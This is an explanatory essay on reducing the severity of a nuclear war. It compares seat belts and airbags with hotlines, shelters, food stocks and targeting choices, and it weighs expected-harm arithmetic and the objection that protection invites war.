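# Limiting the damage of a nuclear war: measures compared with car safety, their costs and the arguments about them

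## How car safety is compared with nuclear war

Most work on the danger of nuclear war aims to prevent it. Diplomats negotiate limits on weapons, inspectors try to keep more countries from building them, and armed forces threaten to strike back so that nobody strikes first, which is called deterrence. A much smaller body of work aims to reduce the *severity* of a war that has already begun, meaning how much harm it does. The chief worry is that a war could grow into a civilisational threat, one that could end organised industrial society across much of the world. The proposals include hotlines that still work after a nuclear explosion, different choices of target, shelters and food supplies.

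Christian Ruhl studies great-power conflict and weapons of mass destruction at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, he compared limiting the damage of a nuclear war to car safety. Rules of the road, stop signs, traffic lights and driving licences help prevent crashes. Seat belts, airbags, ambulances and hospitals limit the harm when cars crash anyway. Ruhl calls the first group "left of crash" and the second "right of crash", as on a timeline. The nuclear equivalents are *left of boom* and *right of boom*, meaning before and after someone uses the first nuclear weapon in a conflict. Ruhl thinks the world today is like one that has cars but no seat belts or airbags.

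Some measures for limiting a nuclear war already exist. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since shortly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, the written version of the argument, Ruhl acknowledges that parts of the US government, including the military command in charge of nuclear forces, plan for ending a nuclear war at the lowest possible level of damage. But private donors and researchers have mostly ignored the subject. Even a "small" nuclear war would be a mass killing of civilians, and Ruhl adds that work on limiting the damage should not legitimise using nuclear weapons, or even owning them.

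### What belts and airbags do

Road-safety researchers used a similar division decades earlier. According to Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, it came from William Haddon, a physician and engineer who became the first director of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets safety standards for cars.

In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) treated injury much as doctors treat a disease, with energy as the cause. Mechanical energy causes the harm in a crash or a fall, heat causes burns, and ionising radiation causes radiation damage. (A nuclear explosion delivers all of these.) People get hurt when too much energy reaches them or when it reaches them too fast, and a good deal can be done about both. The human body can withstand very large forces if something manages them. Baker and Haddon's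 most striking evidence was John Stapp, an Air Force doctor who went from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds while properly strapped in and suffered no permanent injury.

Baker and Haddon then split the course of an injury into three phases, with polio as their parallel:

- *Before the event*, the aim is to keep people away from the hazard. Parents kept children out of swimming pools during polio epidemics. On the road this phase includes sober drivers, working brakes, and barriers between pedestrians and traffic.
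- *During the event*, the aim is to keep the hazard from doing damage although contact has happened, as a vaccine does. Belts, airbags, padded dashboards, guardrails and sign posts that give way all belong here.
- *After the event*, the aim is to save what can still be saved, through rescue, treatment and rehabilitation.

Public-health researchers now usually show the phases of a crash as rows in a grid, the Haddon matrix, whose columns are the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. The example in *A life course approach to injury prevention* lists brakes, graduated licences and speed limits in the first row, for before the crash, and seat belts and airbags in the second, for during it.

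When a car hits a wall, the car stops, but an unbelted driver keeps moving at the car's old speed until they hit something inside it. Kidd, in *Seat belts*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calls this the second collision. A belt ties the driver to the car, so they slow down together while the front of the car crumples and absorbs most of the energy. This makes the driver's slowdown longer, which reduces the force at each moment. The belt also spreads that force over the shoulder, ribs and pelvis, which are strong, and keeps people from flying out of the car. An airbag is a folded bag, usually in the steering wheel or dashboard, that fills with gas as soon as a crash exceeds a set severity and cushions the person behind it.

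Seat belts and airbags greatly reduce deaths in crashes. Kidd reports that belts lower the risk of death by 45% for people in the front seats of cars, and by 60% in SUVs, vans and pickups. Frontal airbags cut driver deaths in frontal crashes by 29%, according to IIHS. Both pages quote NHTSA's estimates that belts saved 20,443 lives in the United States in 2019 and frontal airbags saved 4,330. NHTSA's earlier report, *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019), gives lower figures of 14,955 for belts and 2,790 for airbags. A change of method probably explains the gap, since traffic is unlikely to have changed enough in two years to account for it.

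NHTSA estimates that its car safety standards together prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. That total includes the effects of better brakes and electronic stability control, which prevent crashes, so it is too high for measures that only protect people once a crash happens. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimate that the standards' benefits in 2019 were 23 times their costs counting lost quality of life, and 5 times counting only economic losses.

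Baker and Haddon favoured what they called passive protection, which works without anyone's cooperation, and this preference is useful to keep in mind when considering measures for nuclear war. An airbag is passive, while a seat belt is active because someone has to fasten it on every trip. In 1974 many people would not. Even in new cars that would not start until people in the front seats had gone through the belt sequence, only about half of drivers wore one.

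They also warned against choosing measures by what causes the most crashes. An airbag or a guardrail saves lives whether the driver was drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, or the brakes had failed. Right-of-boom measures appeal largely for the same reason. Nobody knows whether the next nuclear war would start with a false alarm, a misjudged threat or a deliberate attack, and a store of food would help after any of them.

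### Nuclear weapons in 2026

Nine countries have nuclear warheads, the parts of nuclear weapons that explode. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated the following numbers for January 2026 in *World nuclear forces*, the yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). "Deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Those "in storage" would need some preparation before use. The totals for the United States, Russia and France also include retired warheads that await dismantling.

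| Country | Deployed | In storage | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 12,187 |

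Russia and the United States own almost 86% of the world's nuclear warheads, so a war between them could involve more warheads than a war between any other two countries. China's arsenal is growing the fastest, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but even if it reached 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of either the Russian or the US usable stockpile. All these figures are estimates made outside government, and governments are publishing less information than they used to.

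*Strategic* weapons have long ranges, and countries built them to strike each other's homelands. They include intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombs or cruise missiles on heavy bombers. *Tactical*, or non-strategic, weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for use on a battlefield or within a region. Russia has roughly 1,800 tactical weapons and the United States about 200, of which 100 to 120 are probably at air bases in Europe.

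Some tactical nuclear weapons are more powerful than some strategic ones. Yield is usually measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, American ICBMs, which are strategic weapons, have a range of 13,000 kilometres and carry warheads of 300 or 335 kilotons. One of the strategic submarine warheads yields only 8. The only American tactical weapon, the B61-12 bomb, can be set to yield from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, so a tactical strike could be more than three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

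In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A network of command posts, radio links and satellites, called the nuclear command, control and communications system, relays the order to officers in launch bunkers, submarines and bombers, who check its codes and carry it out. They cannot recall a missile after launch. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and both countries watch for launches with satellites and radars. According to Kristensen and Korda, both also require two independent kinds of sensor to report an attack before they authorise retaliation, and China appears to be building a similar system.

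Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all Russian or American, are on high alert, mounted on missiles that crews can fire at short notice. This makes it possible to *launch on warning*, which means firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. Leaders are tempted to do this because of *counterforce*, the practice of aiming nuclear weapons at the other side's nuclear weapons and their command system. A leader who expects to lose missiles in their silos has a reason to fire them before they are destroyed. The military aim of counterforce is *damage limitation*, reducing the harm to one's own side by destroying or intercepting enemy weapons.

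New START, signed in 2010, capped the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and obliged both countries to exchange data about their forces. It did not limit tactical weapons. The treaty expired on schedule in February 2026, and the two countries had not agreed on a successor when SIPRI published its yearbook in June. Outsiders have therefore lost their best source of official numbers. The United States could now exceed the old cap without building new missiles. Each of its 400 ICBMs carries one warhead, but half of them can carry up to three, and another 400 warheads for these missiles are in storage. SIPRI expects both sides to deploy more warheads.

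### The phases of a nuclear war

Haddon's phases also apply to nuclear war, except that the middle phase is much longer and leaders make decisions throughout it. In a car crash, this phase is over in a moment, and nobody decides anything during it. In a nuclear war, it runs from the first detonation to the last, which could take an hour or several months. Leaders may *escalate*, which means increasing the scope or intensity of the fighting past a threshold that at least one side considers significant. They may also work towards *war termination*, the steps by which the two sides stop fighting.

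Their decisions determine whether a war is a *limited nuclear war*, which spares most of the arsenals and most cities, or an *all-out nuclear war*, in which the large nuclear powers fire much of their arsenals. An all-out war might also cause *nuclear winter*, in which soot from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and cools the climate.

"Right of boom" covers both the fighting and its aftermath. Ruhl's two lists for Founders Pledge run roughly as follows:

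- Left of boom: deterrence, disarmament, some arms control, keeping further countries from getting the weapons, peace activism, the norm against nuclear use, limiting and ending conventional wars, and making nuclear use in those wars less likely.
- Right of boom: deterring further escalation, limiting and ending a nuclear war, fighting one after deterrence has failed, missile defence, hotlines, civil defence, understanding and softening a nuclear winter, and planning for politics after the war.

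*Civil defence* means protecting the population with shelters, warning, evacuation, instruction and stored supplies. Ruhl includes food stocks and alternative ways of producing food.

Later sections examine seven kinds of measure, which fall into the phases as follows. Only the comparison of hotlines to a car's horn and hazard lights comes from Ruhl; the others are rough matches.

| Measure | When it acts | Side of boom | Nearest thing on the road |
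|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on fighting | During | Right | None |
| Hotlines | Before and during | Both | Horn and hazard lights |
| Alert levels | Before, to a lesser extent during | Mostly left | More distance in which to brake |
| Counterforce and missile defence | During | Right, though a counterforce strike can start the war | A barrier between the lanes, for missile defence only |
| Choice of targets and size of arsenals | During | Right | Cars with a lower top speed |
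| Shelters and continuity of government | During and after | Right | Belts and airbags |
| Food | After | Right | Ambulances and hospitals |

Some of these placements are debatable, and Ruhl calls the neatness of the left/right division artificial. Alert levels are the hardest to place. Taking missiles off high alert mainly lowers the chance that a false alarm starts a war, which is left of boom, but it may also give leaders more time to think after a first explosion. The table sorts measures by when they take effect, but nearly all the preparation has to come earlier. Carmakers fit seat belts at the factory, and a government would have to plan how to feed people before the bombs fell.

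Haddon's preference for passive protection can also be applied to the measures in the table. Limits on fighting are among the least passive, because they depend on an enemy's cooperation in the middle of a war. Hotlines depend on someone answering at the other end, and shelters depend on people reaching them in time and staying inside. A smaller arsenal comes closest to an airbag, because weapons that nobody built cannot go off, whatever anyone decides during a crisis. By this standard, the measures that depend most on behaviour under extreme stress deserve the most suspicion, though they may still be worth having if their effect would be large enough.

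### Where the comparison is weak

The comparison between car crashes and nuclear war doesn't fail just because a government may start a nuclear war on purpose, while hardly any driver wants to crash. An airbag also works for a driver who crashes on purpose. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* applies Haddon's phases to terrorist attacks on subways, and *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* applies them to warfare between unequal opponents.

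The comparison with car safety is limited because an attacker can plan around protection. Wearing a seat belt doesn't make a crash more violent, but an enemy who wants to destroy a government can find out where its bunkers are and assign more warheads to them. Leaders who chose to start firing can also choose to stop, whereas a car collision can't be stopped partway through. A hotline message that a launch was an accident is useful only if it is true and the other side believes it.

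A seat belt in one car gives other drivers no reason to speed up, though belted drivers may take somewhat more risk themselves. Nuclear powers, however, watch each other's protection and respond to it. SIPRI reports that in 2025 North Korea unveiled and tested highly manoeuvrable missiles designed to evade missile defences. A rival may also see a strong defence as preparation for an attack, because a country that can limit the damage from retaliation has less to fear from striking first.

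This objection is stronger for some of the seven measures than for others. It is serious for counterforce and missile defence, which directly weaken the other side's deterrent. It seems weak for food stocks, since military planners are unlikely to feel threatened by another country's grain.

The comparison is also limited by scale. People hurt in a car crash can be taken to a working hospital, but an all-out nuclear war would destroy many hospitals, ambulances and roads, and outside help might have to come from countries that were themselves short of food. The part of the comparison in which rescue comes from an intact society applies, at best, to a limited war.

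For judging the measures, the comparison's most important weakness is the lack of evidence about nuclear war. Car safety has plenty of evidence. *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) reports an NHTSA estimate of 36,640 traffic deaths in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Engineers can also crash cars deliberately. IIHS has run its own crash tests since 1995 and chooses them using research on which kinds of crash kill and injure the most people.

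Testing matters because sensible ideas can fail. Baker and Haddon describe a professionally made television campaign for seat belts that would have cost about seven million dollars nationally. Researchers first tested it in a town with two separate television cables. They showed the messages many times on one cable, but seat belt use did not go up.

Nobody can run such a trial on a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when a single country had them and nobody could retaliate in kind. Physicists have learned a great deal from test explosions about what one bomb does to a building, so some parts of the problem, such as how thick a shelter wall should be, are better understood than how leaders would behave after the first explosion.

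Researchers use Cold War history, forecasts and wargames instead, and Founders Pledge points out a problem with each. History does not show what would have happened otherwise, forecasts of very rare events are hard to score, and players in a game may not act as they would in a real war. Experts' theories of nuclear war remain untested and are often untestable. Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon in the 1960s, reportedly told a general who objected to his lack of military experience, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." No one has a number for any of the seven measures like the 45% for seat belts.

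## Why reduce the severity of a nuclear war, and whether protection invites one

The case for limiting the damage of a nuclear war rests on three claims: nuclear wars could differ enormously in size, the largest account for most of the expected harm, and efforts to prevent war may fail. If these are true, keeping a war small or helping people survive a large one could save a great many lives. Critics reply that people who feel protected take more risks, so war becomes more likely if it looks survivable.

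### Small wars and large ones

Herman Kahn did most to spread the idea that nuclear wars differ in size. He was a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force. In 1960 the editors of a magazine extract from his lectures said he was arguing against the popular belief that nuclear war was "too mutually annihilating to consider". The Hoover Institution summarizes the message of his book *On Thermonuclear War*, published the same year, as "disasters come in very different sizes".

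One of the book's tables is titled "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", which *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), a Washington Examiner review of a study of Kahn, calls macabre. The rows run from 2 million dead Americans and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery, at a time when the country had about 180 million people. Kahn thought every row was a tragedy, but that a government should still care a great deal about which one it ended up in. The recovery times were little more than guesses. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, who wrote the study, thinks Kahn played down how uncertain the science of survival was, though the reviewer disagrees.

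There is more evidence that the number of deaths could vary widely. Lowry (1966), in *The Postattack Population of the United States*, used RAND's damage model to simulate five attacks and varied the assumptions to get fifteen outcomes. Deaths ranged from about 4 million people (2% of the population) to about 120 million (62%). In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, compared official estimates, and Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces them. In these estimates, an attack on nuclear forces and other military targets would have killed 14% to 27% of Americans if they stayed where they were. If the attacker also targeted the economy and the population, the range was 60% to 88%.

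The gap is even wider between the smallest and largest uses of nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge supposes, for the sake of argument, that a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war 1 billion. Preventing the war would then do 10,000 times as much good as preventing the attack, if both were equally likely and equally hard to prevent.

Limited and all-out nuclear wars are not equally likely, so the useful quantity is *expected* harm, which is the harm from each kind of war multiplied by its chance of happening. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war has a 10% chance of starting in some period, that three in ten such wars would become all-out, and that a limited war would kill 10 million people and an all-out war 1 billion. A limited war then has a 7% chance of happening and accounts for 0.7 million expected deaths. An all-out war has a 3% chance and accounts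 for 30 million, or about 98% of the total.

This result holds even if the assumptions change a lot. If only three nuclear wars in a hundred became all-out, those wars would still account for about three-quarters of expected deaths. Their share would fall to half only if about one war in a hundred became all-out. The death tolls of past wars may show a similar pattern. Founders Pledge cites research suggesting that they follow a power law, a distribution in which most cases are small and a few are very large. But nobody can check whether that holds for nuclear wars.

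### How far prevention can be trusted

Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that a low but steady yearly risk of nuclear war makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years. At 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 63%.

Nobody knows whether 1% is anywhere near right. Scouras describes a 2005 survey by the office of Senator Richard Lugar, which asked experts how likely an attack involving a nuclear explosion was somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and only 18 people chose the most popular range, 1% to 9%. People who managed the same crisis disagreed almost as much. President Kennedy thought the chance of the Soviets going to war over Cuba in 1962 had been between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it at no more than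 1 in 100.

This is a good reason not to rely on prevention alone, but it doesn't show that limiting a war is easier. Founders Pledge makes the weaker claim that a nuclear war might prove hard to prevent but easy to limit, or the other way round, and that it makes sense to prepare for both possibilities.

### The chance of getting past every layer

Engineers call protection by several layers *defence in depth*. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), applied the idea to the worst disasters. They distinguish three layers:

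- *Prevention* lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all.
- *Response* lowers the chance that a catastrophe grows into a global one, at a scale that might threaten civilisation.
- *Resilience* lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in human extinction.

A disaster has to get through all three, so its chance of ending in extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it becomes global, and e is the chance that it then leads to extinction. Both g and e are conditional on the previous layer having failed.

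Extinction is a doubtful endpoint for nuclear war. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth. But the formula works equally well with the collapse of civilisation as the final disaster. Take the earlier figures, a 10% chance of war and a 30% chance that it becomes all-out, and suppose that an all-out war has a 20% chance of ending civilisation. Multiplying them gives 0.6%, and there are three ways to halve it:

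| | Nuclear war starts | It becomes all-out | Civilisation then collapses | All three happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Better prevention | 5% | 30% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Better limits on fighting | 10% | 15% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Better food and shelter | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.3% |

The factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the result. Equal cuts in percentage points, however, have different effects. Taking five points off the chance of war halves the result, while taking five points off the chance of escalation only lowers it from 0.6% to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor a given sum of money can halve the most times.

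So the formula gives no reason to prefer the later layers. If anything, prevention has a slight edge, because even a war that stays limited kills millions. With the illustrative death tolls above, halving the chance of war cuts expected deaths from 30.7 million to 15.4 million, while halving the chance of escalation cuts them to 15.9 million. Anyone who wants to spend the next dollar on reducing severity has to argue that it would achieve more there, either because few people have worked on the problem (neglect) or because it is easier to solve (tractability).

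The argument from neglect is that people who start work on a problem usually make the cheapest improvements first. Private donors have spent nearly all their money on prevention, so there may still be cheap ways to reduce the severity of a nuclear war. Founders Pledge admits that neglect alone is weak evidence, since people may also avoid a field because its ideas are bad.

Tractability is harder to judge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the earth, for example, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. Likewise, if almost any nuclear war would escalate to the full arsenals, work on keeping wars limited would be a poor investment. They class nuclear war as a "leverage" risk, in which a few people can multiply the damage in a single step,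 here through a military chain of command. Such a process offers few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step has a large effect.

The advice to invest in all three layers also depends on the budget. A government can fund all three until the cheap gains run out, but a donor with little money may do best by putting it all into one.

The formula leaves out interactions between the layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge, and this omission matters a lot for nuclear war. If stronger resilience made war more likely, halving the last factor would also raise the first.

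### Present lives and future ones

How much weight the last layer deserves depends partly on whether one counts people who don't exist yet. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a very long history ahead of it.

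In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people, using a catastrophe that kills 80% instead of 99%. Among the British participants who ranked the three outcomes as expected, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the bigger one. This rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a future that would be long and better in every way. The figures for Americans were 19%, 39% and 67%. So Parfit was right about most people's first answer, but many of them seem to give it without thinking about the future. These results don't show which answer is correct.

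If Parfit is right, even a small chance that nuclear war leads to extinction or permanent collapse could outweigh everything else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the chance of a permanent collapse as an open question.

Still, the case for reducing severity doesn't depend on counting future generations. In the illustration above, all-out war accounts for 30 million expected deaths, all of them people alive when the war starts. A measure that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save 3 million lives on average, which would be worth a lot of money even if humanity were sure to recover. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* similarly concludes that nuclear war's likelihood and scale strongly justify prevention and mitigation, though it is unclear whether such a war could plausibly cause extinction.

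The two outlooks would lead to somewhat different spending. Someone who counts only present lives should care about every large group at risk, including those threatened by a limited war, while someone who follows Parfit would concentrate on the worst outcomes and on whatever helps survivors rebuild.

### What safer cars do to drivers

The main objection is that making a nuclear war less severe may make leaders less afraid of the first use of nuclear weapons. Deterrence, as Scouras describes it, depends on the risk that any use could escalate into a holocaust. Kahn recognised the strength of this objection. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), that nations may be "better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction" than by the certainty of something milder.

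Founders Pledge cites China as a country where such fear may already discourage nuclear use. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who study Chinese nuclear strategy, report that Chinese experts don't believe anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. According to Cunningham and Fravel, this belief restrains China's leaders from using nuclear weapons even in a limited way. If those experts came to think that a nuclear war could stay small, the restraint might weaken.

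But if fear were all that mattered, the ideal deterrent would be the Doomsday Machine Kahn imagined, which would automatically destroy the world if anyone attacked the United States. Hardly anyone would want to live with it, because it could fail. Most people therefore accept making war somewhat less frightening in order to make it less destructive if it came.

Economists have studied the same trade-off on the road and call it *risk compensation*, meaning that people take more risk because they are better protected. The best-known study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies had implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices that the law had begun to require. Peltzman concluded that the regulations had not reduced deaths, because changes in how people drove had cancelled almost the whole benefit.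 Figures over time suggested that fewer people inside cars died but that more pedestrians died and more non-fatal crashes happened, though comparisons between states did not show this shift.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav ran a stronger test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They used figures on belt use in every US state to follow what happened as states passed seat belt laws. Belt use lowered total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

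Risk compensation does happen in some settings. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Racing drivers judge risk as part of their job and gain something from taking more of it.

For ordinary drivers, then, the evidence is against Peltzman's claim that careless driving cancels the benefit. It is less clear whether a government resembles an ordinary driver or a racing driver. Commuters rarely think about their seat belts, whereas a nuclear power has rivals to beat and employs staff to work out what it could get away with, so the racing result may be more relevant. But even a well-protected country would lose far more in a nuclear war than a racing driver usually loses in a crash.

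### How large a rise in risk would cancel the benefit

A little algebra shows how strong the effect would have to be. Let P be the chance of a nuclear war and H the harm it would do, so that expected harm is P × H. Suppose a measure cuts the harm by a share s and multiplies the chance of war by k. Expected harm becomes

k × P × (1 − s) × H

This is greater than P × H only if k is greater than 1/(1 − s). For a 20% cut in harm, that threshold is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a 25% rise in the chance of war would cancel the cut exactly. Any larger rise would make the measure harmful on balance.

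| Cut in harm | Rise in the chance of war that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

These rises are relative, so a 25% rise takes a 4% chance of war to 5%. If protection is weak, a small rise could outweigh its benefit, while a measure that removed most of the harm would have to make war several times as likely before it did net damage.

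Official estimates from 1979 showed evacuation lowering deaths from an attack whose targets included the American population from between 60% and 88% of the population to between 47% and 51%. That is a cut of about 22% if the low ends of the ranges are compared, and 42% if the high ends are. Roughly, a 28% rise in the chance of war would cancel the smaller cut, and a 73% rise would cancel the larger. Evacuation in particular could conceivably cause such a rise, because emptying the cities during a crisis could look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

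The cut in the rule means a cut in total expected harm, across all the wars that might happen. Suppose a measure saved half the people who would die in a limited war but did nothing in an all-out war. With the illustrative figures above, it would lower total expected deaths by only about 1%, so a rise of just over 1% in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. A measure that saved half the people who would die in an all-out war would still lower expected deaths unless the chance of war rose by nearly 96%. The objection is therefore strongest against measures that make small nuclear wars more bearable, and those are also the wars that a leader is most likely to start on purpose.

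Experts' estimates of the chance of nuclear war run from 0 to 100%, so no one could measure a 25% change in it. Scouras concludes that we often don't know whether a measure would do good or harm on balance, and the leading example is the reduction of nuclear arsenals. Anyone who rejects food stocks because they make war less frightening should have the same worry about partial nuclear disarmament.

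### Whether leaders behave like drivers

Ruhl of Founders Pledge takes the objection seriously, and raised it when 80,000 Hours asked whether there were any good reasons not to fund this work. Ruhl's replies to it concern accidents, how leaders think about deaths, and the credibility of threats.

Ruhl grants that fear of crashing may well keep drivers careful, but some drivers are drunk, and nuclear decision-makers have been drunk too. Fear also doesn't prevent accidents caused by equipment malfunctions, such as computer faults.

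The break-even rule shows how much this reply is worth. If accidents cause some of the risk and protection doesn't affect them, only deliberate wars can become more common, and they have to rise further to cancel the benefit. To find out how much further, divide the break-even rise by the share of the risk that comes from deliberate choices. For a 20% cut in harm, the usual figure is 25%. If half the risk is deliberate, deliberate wars would have to rise by 50%. If only a tenth is, they would have to rise by 250%. (This assumes that accidental and deliberate wars would do equal harm.)

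Protection may, however, affect the risk of accidental war. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn wanted nuclear powers to fear such a war so much that they would accept high costs and less effective forces to avoid it. Leaders who felt protected might worry less and spend less on safeguards. But protection might also make a false alarm less likely to start a war, because a leader who believes the country could survive a first strike has less reason to fire before the warning is confirmed. The possibility of accidental war therefore considerably weakens the objection that protection invites war, but doesn't remove it.

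Ruhl also doubts that leaders weigh whether a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people or 2 billion. In Ruhl's view, they think the prospect is horrifying, and then think about the next election or whether they will look weak. Ruhl offers to bet that players in an experimental wargame would respond about equally to 100 million and 200 million American deaths.

The bet is not evidence, however. Kahn's work offers only an impression that the public hardly distinguished between 2 million and 100 million deaths in the early 1950s, but did by the end of the decade. If that is right, people can learn to make the distinction. The wargame would also test only the easier part of the claim, because leaders may be indifferent between 100 million and 200 million deaths and still care strongly whether their own country, government or family would survive. A shelter programme or a missile shield might seem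 to make that survival more likely, even if it reduced the death toll only modestly.

The reply is much stronger for nuclear winter. Scouras reports that the US Department of Defense does not consider nuclear winter in its policies or military planning, although it has argued that the prospect helps deterrence by making war more horrific. If planners ignore nuclear winter, making it less deadly can hardly tempt them to risk a war. Ruhl adds that many of those who starved would be very poor people in countries far from the fighting, and that political leaders in rich countries already let such people die every day without doing much about it. A plan to feed them is unlikely to make a president more willing to risk nuclear war.

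Peltzman's argument about risk compensation applies only when the better-protected person also decides how fast to go. Protecting pedestrians gives drivers far less reason to speed than protecting the drivers does. In a nuclear war, most of the world's people would be in the pedestrians' position, with no say in the decisions that endanger them. In Kahn's words, they "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Ruhl, suggested giving priority to measures that are especially unlikely to enter leaders' calculations, and Ruhl agreed. The rule seems sensible, and it favours supplying food to countries outside the war over building bunkers for the governments fighting it.

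*Credible threats.* Ruhl also suggests that protection might make war less likely, because a threat is easier to believe if carrying it out would not destroy the country that makes it. Kahn and other RAND strategists had made a similar case against the Eisenhower administration's policy of "massive retaliation", which raised the prospect of an all-out strike in answer to any serious provocation. Kahn did not think an American president would bring about the destruction of the United States in response to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and he wanted more limited options.

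But more credible threats don't clearly mean fewer wars. Shelters in one country make its threats more believable, which should deter its enemies. They also mean that the country would lose less by starting or escalating a fight. The overall result depends on which effect is stronger, and nobody has measured either.

Ruhl's replies are also in some tension. If leaders pay no attention to how bad a war would be, protection can't embolden them, but it can't make their threats more credible either. Protection would make threats more credible only if an enemy noticed that the United States had become harder to destroy and drew the right conclusion. Both replies can be true only if leaders ignore large differences in death tolls but notice whether a country would survive. That is plausible, but it brings back the worry about shelters and missile shields.

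Founders Pledge also replies that civil defence makes an attacker less sure of what an attack would achieve. This could discourage a cautious attacker, though an attacker could also respond by firing more warheads. Cooperation might avoid some of these problems. In the 1960s Steuart Pittman, the Pentagon official in charge of civil defence, proposed treating it as a form of arms control. The two superpowers would begin by exchanging technical knowledge and might later agree to scrap their largest weapons. Pittman hoped this would make war less destructive and less likely. If both sides get the same protection and can see what the other is doing, neither has much reason to see the other's civil defence as preparation for a first strike.

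### Whether it is wrong to plan for a nuclear war

Some people object to the planning itself, whatever its effect on the chance of war. James Newman, reviewing Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* for *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and doubted that its author could exist. In an extract on the website of the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, Kahn complained that many critics didn't care whether the book was correct and thought that nobody should have written it.

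One form of the objection is that nuclear weapons are so evil that the only decent response is to abolish them. Founders Pledge accepts that a donor with this view may reasonably ignore work on severity, because it does nothing to bring about abolition. But the view doesn't explain why someone shouldn't store food as well. Abolition would take time even if every government agreed to it tomorrow. And people don't usually think that doctors who treat the wounded approve of the war.

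In a published reply to a critic, which shares the title of Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn granted that technical study cannot settle moral questions by itself, but said that moral judgement without such knowledge would rest on "ignorance or error". According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Kahn later argued that it is immoral for a government to rely on deterrence and have no plan for its failure. This is a strong point against governments that own nuclear weapons. The historian Edward Geist observed that during the Cold War both superpowers were prepared to risk the destruction of civilisation but made comparatively little effort to save it.

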